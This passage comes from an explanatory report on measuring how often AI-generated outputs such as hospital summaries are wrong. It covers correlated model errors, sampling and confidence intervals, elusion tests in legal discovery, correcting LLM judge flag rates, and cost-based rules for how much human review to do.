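Part of this overlap arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be common to all of them. Kim and colleagues also found that an LLM judge whose own answers served as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

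Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, then subtracted the rate expected by chance given the models' error rates and how tempting each option was. Their scale works like kappa, with 0 for chance. Across 38 models, the score averaged 0.167 for pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar. They measured similarity with a file-compression program, which saves more space on two texts together when the texts share patterns. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. A team choosing a second model could use a test like this, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

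Voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports a similar problem in selecting papers for reviews. The models agreed well (Gwet's AC1 of 0.864) but were often wrong, so there was little to gain from combining them.

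### Double extraction

Systematic reviewers compared independent outputs long before language models existed. Two people extract the same fields from each paper without seeing each other's work, then compare results, and a third person settles disagreements by checking the paper. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review that found typical error rates of 15% to over 40% for single extraction, and says that double extraction reduces errors without eliminating them. A model can now replace one of the two people, or two models can replace both.

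How much this helps depends on how often the extractors make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of fields. In the first case below, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong value half the time. In the second case, both are wrong on 2.5% of fields, and they give the same wrong value on 2% of fields.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
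| Both right | 90.25% | 92.5% |
| Same wrong value | 0.125% | 2% |
| Different values | 9.625% | 5.5% |
| Share of agreed values that are wrong | 0.14% | 2.1% |

The last row divides the same wrong values by all agreed values, which is 0.125 ÷ 90.375 in the first case and 2 ÷ 94.5 in the second. The second pair agrees more often, leaving the adjudicator less to do, but its agreed values are wrong about 15 times as often. A high agreement rate between two extractors therefore doesn't prove that double extraction is working.

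Real pairs of models tend to make errors in the same places. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 fields from eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and adolescents. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. Both were wrong on 15 of the same fields, compared with the one or two expected if their errors were independent.

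In the same results, the two models received the same grade on 358 fields, and both were fully correct on 315 of these, or 88%. On the other 26 fields, GPT-5.2 was fully correct 13 times, Gemini 11 times and neither twice. Where their grades differed, either model alone was therefore about as likely to be wrong as right, but both models had failed on most of the faulty fields. Vivekanantha and colleagues report that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but their counts add up to 339, or 88.3%. The sample is small, and the surgeon in training who graded the answers knew which model had produced them.

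A person and a model may be a better pair if they tend to make different mistakes, and some evidence suggests they do. When nearly all of the seven models disagreed with the published calcium-binding dataset, Romanov and colleagues found errors in the dataset, including a wrong conversion factor and a wrong temperature. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers, and a 5.2% error rate for the model. Whether the model makes a good second extractor also depends on how many of its errors a human reviewer would share.

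Adjudicators' time is limited, and some disagreements matter little. In the brain-stimulation trials, many were only differences in wording. Young and colleagues were more concerned about rare errors that all four models shared, such as one on a trial that combined non-invasive treatments with implanted electrodes. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) compared a human reference with the majority vote of three models on whether administrative descriptions of funding were research, not research or unclear. The two differed on 41% of the descriptions, but these accounted for only 16% of the money. An adjudicator could start with the disagreements that involve the largest sums.

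A team can also require more models to agree before it accepts a value. Courvoisier and colleagues found that this raised accuracy but left more trial abstracts undecided.

### What agreement can and cannot certify

Disagreement between outputs is a good reason for a person to check a value. In extraction from documents, agreement makes a value more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on the models, the fields and the instructions. A team can measure this only by checking a random sample of the values on which outputs agree against the sources.

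Agreement between outputs is weakest as evidence that nothing is missing. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested several models on data extraction for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The models' extractions were usually right, but all of the models left out key information. On the knee-surgery papers, both models gave partly correct answers for 28 fields, and most of the errors were omissions of minor details. In the Slovak judgments on driving while banned, human annotators disagreed 21 times on the field for additional traffic violations, and in 18 of those cases one had recorded a violation that the other had left out. Two runs of the model agreed on this field with a kappa of 0.60, but the kappa between the model and the reference was only 0.08.

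Comparing runs can recover a fact that only some of them omit. A team can collect every fact that appears in any run, check each against the source, and decide whether the reader needs it. This gives the team more to check. Similarly, in screening, keeping every paper that either of two models selects finds more relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones. But if all five summaries of Mrs Hale's consultation omit her penicillin allergy, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

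## Estimating the error rate from samples and judge verdicts

To estimate how often errors such as Mrs Hale's missing allergy get past the automated checks, people have to compare a random sample of outputs with their sources. Random selection lets the team calculate how far the sample's error rate is likely to be from the true one. Summaries that users complained about don't allow this, because users complain only about errors they notice.

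### A simple random sample

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 summaries. Reviewers check 400 chosen at random and find 24 defective, which is 6%. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share found defective and n is the number reviewed. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.7% to 8.3%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 reviews. The size of the whole collection hardly matters: 400 reviews say about as much about a million summaries as about 10,000.

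The formula works badly when the sample contains only a few defects. For 2 defects in 100 summaries, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, although an error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software offers, gives 0.6% to 7.0%.

When a sample contains no defects, the formula gives a margin of zero, so the rule of three is a better guide. If the true defect rate is d, the chance of drawing n sound summaries in a row is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for d gives an upper 95% bound of about 3 ÷ n. Finding no defects in 300 summaries puts the bound near 1%, while a clean sample of 30 is compatible with a defect rate of almost 10%. A single defect among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To show that fewer than one summary in 1,000 is defective, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 without finding a defect.

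### Several summaries of one patient

These calculations treat each summary as independent evidence. But 400 summaries might come from 80 patients, with five for each, and a confusing record could produce the same defect in several of the five. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the number of summaries per patient and ρ is the correlation between defects in summaries of the same patient. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 400 summaries then carry as much information as 182 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.3 points to 3.5. The rule of three suffers in the same way. In the extreme case where a patient's summaries are either all sound or all defective, 300 clean summaries of 60 patients count as only 60, and the upper bound is 5%.

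The simplest remedy is to sample one summary per patient. If that isn't possible, a program can bootstrap by repeatedly drawing patients at random with replacement, keeping each patient's summaries together, and recalculating the defect rate each time. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) likewise keeps two models' answers to the same question together when comparing the models.

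### Reviewers who miss errors

The error rate measured in a sample includes only the defects reviewers found, and reviewers often miss a large share. Suppose they catch 65% of defective summaries, as in the earlier example with 40 planted errors. If they never reject a sound one, a measured rate of 6% implies a true rate of 6% ÷ 0.65, or 9.2%. The interval for that 65% ran from about 50% to 78%, so the true rate could be from 7.7% to 12%, before accounting for sampling error in the 6%. If reviewers find no defects in 300 summaries, the upper bound on the true rate also rises, from 1% to about 1.5%.

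False alarms have the opposite effect. If the same reviewers also wrongly reject 2% of sound summaries, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.65 − 0.02), or 6.3%. A 2% false-alarm rate is easy to overlook, but here it almost cancels out the effect of missing 35% of the defects. This is another reason to include sound summaries in the test with planted errors.

### What an elusion test can show

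Lawyers have long sampled the documents that a filter discards. In American civil litigation, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. A company may hold millions of emails, so it usually selects documents with keyword searches or technology-assisted review, in which software predicts which documents are relevant. The documents not selected form the null set. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set, and the share they find relevant is the elusion rate. The equivalent for summaries is the share of defective summaries among those that passed a check.

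A very low elusion rate can be misleading. In the patent dispute *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Deal Genius read 2,397 documents from its null set and found 2 relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By the time Favro, the court's special master, ruled in 2023, the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that it contained about 530 relevant ones. That was about ten times the 54 documents Deal Genius had just produced from the disputed searches, although it had produced more than 2,000 others earlier. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the actual number of relevant documents in the null set could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

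One more keyword search then found 28 relevant documents in the null set, none of which had been in the sample. Favro thought the huge number of irrelevant emails had made the test unreliable, and a random sample of that size would indeed miss all 28 about 89% of the time. He ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search despite the low elusion rate.

Parties still use the elusion rate as a target. In July 2026, a federal court in California entered an agreed protocol for document review in James v. Cerebras, a copyright case. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the protocol sets a maximum elusion rate of 3%. Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* reports that the sample must give a margin of error of two points at 95% confidence, and that the parties must confer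 and take corrective measures if the rate exceeds the maximum. A two-point margin requires a sample of up to about 2,400 documents, six times as many as the five-point margin that Twigger describes as common.

Twigger considers the 3% limit aggressive, but how strict it is depends on how rare the relevant documents are. If 2% of a hospital's summaries were defective, a checker that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 2% and meet the limit. The protocol sensibly also requires the parties to report recall (also called sensitivity), the share of all relevant documents that the process found.

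### Sampling each group separately

To estimate recall, reviewers have to sample both the documents the process selected and those it did not. This is stratified sampling, which divides a collection into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a validation sample of 3,000 documents for reviews that used software. The following example applies the order's method to invented totals.

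| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected as relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 60,000 | 500 | 25 | 3,000 |
| Excluded by software | 1,500,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 30,000 |

The estimated recall is 90,000 ÷ 123,000, or 73%. The elusion rate among the documents the software excluded is only 2%, but that group is so large that it contains almost a quarter of all relevant documents.

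ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set (the documents the software excluded) can overestimate recall. In its example, a company that did this would treat all 100,000 selected documents as relevant, overlook the 3,000 that its reviewers had wrongly rejected, and report a recall of 100,000 ÷ 130,000, or 77%.

The order has two other features worth copying for summaries. The expert who checks the sample gets all 3,000 documents together, with nothing to show which group each came from or how anyone had coded it. The order also describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't make that figure decisive, because the importance of the missed documents matters too.

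Outsiders may never see these estimates. In June 2026, a federal court refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for a review by generative AI, because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the ruling for treating generative AI like earlier review software. But the other side may need the elusion estimate to discover a deficiency. There is also no settled standard to hold a company to, because federal courts have rarely addressed what counts as successful discovery, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which makes the tool that LinkedIn used.

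### Correcting a judge's flag rate

An LLM judge can check every summary, which removes the need for a sample, but the judge makes mistakes of its own. Suppose 6% of the hospital's 10,000 summaries are defective, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 420 | 940 | 1,360 |
| Passed | 180 | 8,460 | 8,640 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

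The judge flags 13.6% of the summaries, more than twice the true defect rate, yet it misses 180 defective summaries, or 30% of the total defects. Because those 180 make up only 2.1% of the summaries it passed, the judge would still meet a 3% limit on elusion.

If the hospital knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flag rate. Flags come from defective summaries that the judge catches and sound ones that it wrongly rejects:

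flag rate = sensitivity × defect rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − defect rate).

Solving for the defect rate gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

defect rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In symbols, D = (F + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1). In the example, this is (0.136 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.036 ÷ 0.60, or 6%.

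*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction and provides an interval for it. Its formulas swap the meanings of sensitivity and specificity used here, because it estimates the share of correct outputs rather than the defect rate. Its "sensitivity" is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, which is specificity here. The defect rate is 1 minus the accuracy it estimates.

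In practice, nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The hospital has to estimate them from a calibration set, which people and the judge have both labelled. Suppose this set contains 200 defective and 200 sound summaries. With Lee and colleagues' terms converted, the variance of the corrected rate is

variance = [F(1 − F) ÷ N + D² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ 200 + (1 − D)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ 200] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²,

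where N is the number of summaries the judge checked. The three terms in the square brackets are very unequal.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Size, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 10,000 | 11.8 |
| Sensitivity | 0.06² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 | 3.8 |
| Specificity | 0.94² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200 | 397.6 |

They add up to 413.2 millionths, so the margin is 1.96 × √0.0004132 ÷ 0.60 = 0.066. The corrected estimate is therefore 6% plus or minus 6.6 percentage points, an interval that includes zero.

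Specificity accounts for 96% of the uncertainty because nearly all the summaries are sound. Lowering the true specificity by one point would add 94 false alarms, while lowering sensitivity by one point would remove only 6 flags. With a sample of 200 sound summaries, specificity can be estimated only to within about 4 points. An estimate of 0.94 would give a corrected defect rate of 11.9%, and an estimate of 0.86 would give a rate slightly below zero.

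To find 200 defective summaries at a defect rate of 6%, reviewers would also have to read about 3,300 randomly chosen ones. The hospital could plant errors instead, but these may be easier or harder for the judge to detect than real ones. If the hospital collected defective summaries only from those the judge had flagged, it would overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

A random calibration set of 400 summaries would contain about 24 defective and 376 sound ones. That balance reduces the margin of error to 5.2 points. But the hospital could get a margin of 2.3 points by ignoring the judge and counting the defects in those 400 reviews.

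Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than direct human review with the same number of labels. Their condition implies that at a defect rate of 6%, a judge would have to be right about 95% of the time on both defective and sound summaries. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Current models may meet it more often, but a team can only tell by testing them on its own documents.

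### Using the judge to sharpen human review

Prediction-powered inference gives the judge a smaller role. People review a random sample, and the judge's verdicts correct for the luck of which summaries the sample happened to include. In the tuned version,

defect rate = defect rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the sample),

or D = d + λ(f₂ − f₁), where d is the share of the sample that reviewers call defective, and f₁ and f₂ are the judge's flag rates in the sample and in the rest.

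Suppose that reviewers find 27 defects in 400 summaries, or 6.75%. The judge flags 15.5% of those 400 but 13.5% of the other 9,600, so the sample probably contains slightly more than its share of defective summaries, and the estimate should come down. The multiplier λ sets the size of the reduction, and its best value depends on how well a flag predicts a defect. Here, 30.9% of flagged summaries are defective, compared with 2.1% of the rest, a difference of about 0.29. A small adjustment for sample size brings λ to 0.28, and the estimate becomes 6.75% + 0.28 × (13.5% − 15.5%), or 6.2%.

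The original version of the method sets λ to 1, as if every flag were a real defect. This would lower the estimate to 4.75%. The method would still be right on average over many samples, but its margin of 3.3 points is wider than the margin without the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tuned version is more precise. For yes-or-no labels, it also proves that no standard method using the same data does better in large samples.

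The gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the reviewers'. Their correlation in the example is 0.42, and its square is 0.173. The 9,600 summaries that only the judge has checked make up 96% of the collection, so the variance falls by 0.96 × 17.3%, or about 17%:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.173)) = 0.021.

That is 2.1 points instead of 2.3, which is worth about 80 extra human reviews.

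The hospital can do slightly better by using the flags to choose which summaries people read, as in the chicken case. Suppose reviewers check 200 flagged summaries and 200 that the judge passed. The estimate weights the defect rate in each group by the group's share of all summaries, 13.6% and 86.4%, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.136² × 0.309 × 0.691 ÷ 200 + 0.864² × 0.021 × 0.979 ÷ 200) = 0.019.

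| Method | Human labels | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected judge rate | 200 defective and 200 sound | 6.6 points |
| Human review alone | 400 at random | 2.3 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 400 at random | 2.1 points |
| Stratified review | 200 flagged and 200 passed | 1.9 points |

Stratified review helps because flagged summaries contain 70% of the defects, but a random sample of 400 would include only about 54 flagged summaries. The best split, roughly 135 flagged and 265 passed, reduces the margin of error only to 1.8 points, so an even split is good enough. Stratified review requires the judge to check every summary before the team chooses its sample, whereas prediction-powered inference also works with random reviews already completed.

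None of these designs gives a precise count of the defects the judge misses. Reviewers would expect to find only about four defective summaries among 200 that the judge passed. An exact interval for four in 200 runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or about 50 to more than 400 missed defects in the whole collection. A team that cares most about missed defects should devote a larger share of its reviews to summaries the judge has passed.

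Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real choices between chatbot answers, using about 40 to 50 human-labeled comparisons per test. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for tuned prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction, and an interval of 96 points rules out almost nothing. The judges in these tests were weak, and choosing the better chatbot answer is more a matter of taste than deciding whether a record mentions an allergy.

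### Using old calibration labels on a new system

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the Rogan-Gladen correction can use calibration labels from January to correct the judge's flag rate in June, even if the defect rate has changed. Prediction-powered inference can't do this, because it assumes that the reviewed outputs are a random sample of the outputs whose defect rate is being estimated. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, changing the share of correct outputs biased the other corrections but not Rogan-Gladen.

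A judge's accuracy may also change with a new system, for example because the system writes in a different style. Fiedler tested what happens when two models share one set of calibration labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. Two judges then read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct option. For the shared calibration, Fiedler used labels for Qwen's answers only, as a company might when it compares a new model with one it has already tested.

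In biology, Gemma was in fact the better model, with 76.6% of answers correct to Qwen's 71.8%. The corrected estimates reversed the result.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected judge verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| 95% interval for the shared correction | −49.3 to −19.4 | −34.1 to −11.7 |

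The main cause was that the judges accepted the two models' correct answers at different rates. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction then magnified the mistake. When two models share a calibration set, their corrected difference is the raw difference between their scores divided by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Youden's J was 0.38 for Mistral Large on Qwen's answers, so a raw difference of −12.7 became a corrected difference of about −33.

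Calibrating the judge separately on each model avoided the confident reversal, but with Mistral Large the Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The judge's J on Gemma's answers was 0.09, barely better than guessing. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels got the direction right, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that still excluded the true value.

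Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before sharing a calibration between models. This check would have given a clear warning in biology, but it can miss smaller problems. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal, and the differences in J could have been chance. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

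These were weak judges on difficult questions, so a judge of summaries may not fail as badly. The hospital's judge, with a J of 0.60, would still magnify errors. If its specificity were four points lower on a new model's summaries than on the old one's, the old calibration would overstate the new model's defect rate by about six points, which is as much as the true rate itself. The hospital should therefore have people label some of the new model's summaries before it compares the two models. It should do the same for a new ward, language or type of document.

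### When the human labels are wrong or disputed

All these methods assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose the hospital's reviewers recognise only 65% of the 600 defective summaries and never reject a sound one. Direct review, prediction-powered inference and stratified review would then all put the defect rate at 3.9% on average instead of 6%, and more reviews would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

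The Rogan-Gladen correction would do the same if it were calibrated on a random sample labeled by these reviewers. Of the 210 defective summaries that the reviewers thought sound, the judge would flag about 147 if it and the reviewers tend to miss different errors. The calibration would count those correct flags as false alarms, lowering the judge's estimated specificity from 90% to 88.7% and the corrected rate to 3.9%. To detect this, the hospital needs planted errors or a slower second review of some of the sample by people who have not seen the first verdicts.

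Disagreement between competent reviewers is harder to correct, because there may be no single true rate to estimate. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have a fixed procedure for settling their differences, and suggest that if they don't, the target might have to be the spread of human judgements. A simpler approach is to report two rates, as the specimen review standard does. Suppose that among 400 random summaries, experts agree that 24 are defective and consider either answer reasonable for another 16. The defect rate is 6.0% plus or minus 2.3 points if the disputed summaries count as sound, and 10.0% plus or minus 2.9 points if they count as defective. The judge's sensitivity and specificity will also differ between the two definitions, so it needs a separate calibration for each. Reviewing 4,000 summaries instead of 400 would reduce both margins to less than a point, but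 the gap of about four points would remain until someone decided how the standard should treat disputed cases.

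## Setting the level of human review from the error rates

A hospital that estimates 6% of its AI-generated summaries are defective still has to decide how many summaries staff should review before use. It could review every summary, or only those that an automated check flags plus a random sample of the rest. It could audit random samples only, which measures quality but leaves nearly all the defects in place. Or it could have people write the summaries instead. The best choice depends on the cost of a review, the share of defects that reviewers catch, and the harm a defect causes if it reaches a reader.

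### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a summary has a probability p of being defective and an uncorrected defect causes an average loss of L. A review costs c, and reviewers detect a share r of defective summaries. Using the summary unread has an expected loss of p × L. Reviewing it costs c and leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. Review is therefore cheaper when

c + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L, or p > c ÷ (r × L).

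If a review costs £4, reviewers catch 80% of defects and a missed defect costs £200, a summary is worth reviewing only if its chance of being defective exceeds 4 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 2.5%. If a missed defect costs £1,000, that threshold falls to 0.5%. If it costs £200 but reviewers catch only 40% of defects, the threshold rises to 5%. The cost of a review is the easiest of these numbers to find. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate.

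Reviewers can also damage a sound summary. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a version of the rule from the chance that an error remains after review, whether the AI or the reviewer caused it. If reviewers spoil 1% of sound summaries, and a spoiled summary does as much harm as any other defective one, the threshold at £1,000 rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes separately: errors corrected, errors accepted, correct outputs changed needlessly, and ambiguous cases passed to someone else.

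### Four policies for 10,000 summaries

In the running example, 600 of the hospital's 10,000 summaries are defective. The LLM judge flags 1,360 summaries, of which 30.9% are defective, and passes 8,640, of which 2.1% are defective. If each missed defect loses £200, the 2.5% threshold lies between the two rates, so people should review only the flagged summaries. If each loses £1,000, the threshold falls below both rates, so every summary merits review.

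Reviewers who read only the flagged summaries catch 80% of the 420 defects in them and miss 84. The judge missed another 180, so 264 defects remain. Under this policy, a defect gets corrected only if the judge and the reviewer both catch it, which happens 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of the time. Reading every summary therefore leaves fewer defects only if reviewers catch more than 56% of all defects.

| Policy | Reviews | Defects left | Total cost if L = £200 | Total cost if L = £1,000 |
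|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit 500 at random, 80% detection | 500 | 576 | £117,200 | £578,000 |
| Review flagged only, 80% detection | 1,360 | 264 | £58,240 | £269,440 |
| Review everything, 80% detection | 10,000 | 120 | £64,000 | £160,000 |
| Review everything, 60% detection | 10,000 | 240 | £88,000 | £280,000 |

The scenario in the last row is a real possibility, because reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. Nearly one in three flagged summaries is defective, compared with one in 17 across the whole collection. If each missed defect costs £1,000, reviewers who read everything must catch more than about 62% of defects for this to cost less than reading only the flagged summaries. If the hospital reads everything, it should probably keep the flagged summaries in a separate queue, so that reviewers don't come to them after an hour of reading sound ones.

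Doing without the system has costs too. Suppose a person can write a summary for £12 and 1% of those summaries are defective under the same review standard. With 80% detection throughout, the cheapest policy is then:

| Loss from a missed defect | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below about £11 | Audit samples only |
| £11 to £240 | Review flagged summaries |
| £240 to £4,000 | Review everything |
| Above £4,000 | Have people write the summaries |

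If reading everything lowers detection to 60%, full review is never the cheapest option. Reviewing the flagged summaries costs least up to about £700, and writing by hand costs least above that. This depends on the assumed 1% defect rate for human writers, which the hospital would have to measure.

Reviewing a random sample of passed summaries along with the flagged ones removes few defects. In a sample of 200, about four would be defective, and reviewers would expect to find about three of those. The sample is still worth reviewing because it is the hospital's only direct evidence about the summaries that otherwise go unread. But 200 summaries are too few to show whether the defect rate is below the 2.5% threshold, so the hospital needs a larger sample before it can confidently leave the passed summaries unread.

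When reviewers can't read every summary worth reviewing, they should start with those where review reduces cost the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this order minimises cost for any fixed number of reviews, if the estimated error probabilities are accurate, and that each extra review saves no more than the one before. In the example, reviewers remove one defect for every four flagged summaries they read, but only one for every 60 passed summaries.

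### When the judge and the reviewer miss the same errors

The figure of 120 remaining defects is right only if reviewers catch 80% of the 180 defects the judge missed, the same rate as for flagged defects. They may catch far fewer, because some errors, such as the allergy missing from summary C, are hard for both the judge and the reviewers to notice.

If reviewers catch only 30% of the defects that the judge missed, reading everything leaves 84 + 126 = 210 defects. The 8,640 extra reviews then remove 54 defects instead of 144, or one for every 160 reviews. The extra reviews are worth paying for only if a missed defect costs more than £640, up from £240.

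Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the judge and the reviewers both check every summary, their misses are unrelated, and an alarm from either one leads to a correction. Under those conditions, 6% of the defects (0.30 × 0.20), or 36, would survive.

Adding more judges has the same problem, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the same arithmetic as for several summaries of one patient, those ten judges are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. Confident errors overlap even more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) selected 84 cases in which a decision model had been confidently wrong, and LLM judges repeated its answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected. *When the Judge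 Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors were not independent even between judges from different model families, although all the judges shared one prompt.

These studies compared models with other models, so they don't show how often a judge and a human reviewer miss the same errors. A hospital can measure this by giving both the same planted errors and counting how many of the judge's misses the reviewers catch. Shared errors also affect the judge's measured accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes how to correct that accuracy for known rates of human error, but the correction works only if the judge's errors and the human errors are unrelated.

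### When some errors are much worse than others

Using the average loss per defect can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose 60 of the 600 defects are severe, such as a missing allergy, and cost £1,100 each, while the other 540 cost £100 each. The average is still £200. But judges are poor at detecting omissions, so suppose this one flags only 24 of the 60 severe defects and 396 of the other 540.

The passed summaries now contain 36 severe defects and 144 others, with a total loss of £54,000, or £6.25 per summary. Reviewers who catch 80% of both would save £5.00 per summary at a cost of £4, so review is worthwhile. Using the average loss of £200, the saving would have appeared to be only £3.33. With two grades of severity, the rule becomes

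review when r₁p₁L₁ + r₂p₂L₂ > c,

where each grade has its own detection rate, probability and loss. The detection rates matter as much as the losses. If reviewers catch only half of the severe defects in the passed summaries, the saving falls to about £3.60 and full review no longer pays.

A narrower check may be better than either policy. Suppose someone compares only the allergies and medicines in each passed summary with the record, at £1 a summary, and catches 80% of the severe defects. This costs £8,640 and prevents £31,680 of losses, a net gain of £23,040. Fully reviewing the same summaries at 80% detection would give a net gain of only £8,640.

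Severity should also affect which outputs people review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, whether a reviewer can fix it, and the resources the review takes. When reviewers could read 20% of the outputs, ranking by all four factors let through about as many wrong answers as ranking by the chance of an error alone, but it did better on a weighted measure of the remaining errors. This advantage depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers could fix.

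### Accepting only the verdicts that earn it

Many judges can give a confidence score with each verdict, and a team can send an output to a person when the score falls below a chosen cut-off. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes selective evaluation, a method that uses a calibration set labelled by people to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee on the verdicts the judge accepts. The method starts with the strictest cut-off, at which the judge accepts only its most confident verdicts, and calculates an upper confidence bound on their error rate. It then relaxes the cut-off step by step and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the target error rate.

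Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that at most 2% of the summaries that skip review are defective, and it has 500 randomly chosen, labeled summaries.

| Summaries accepted at this cut-off | Defective among them | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 250 | 1 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% |

The procedure stops at 250, so half of all summaries go to reviewers. At the next cut-off, the observed error rate was only 0.7%, but 300 summaries are too few to rule out a true rate above 2%.

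The upper bound makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues tested the method on choices between two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. They tried a cheap judge first and passed the case to stronger ones when it was not confident. This combination decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they instead used GPT-4 alone and set its cut-off from its observed error rate, without an upper bound, it decided a similar share of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The models are now old, but a stronger judge would mainly raise the share of cases decided. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the same idea to a judge that sees each pair in both orders. The judge's accepted choices were wrong 9.7% to 9.9% of the time, just within a 10% target.

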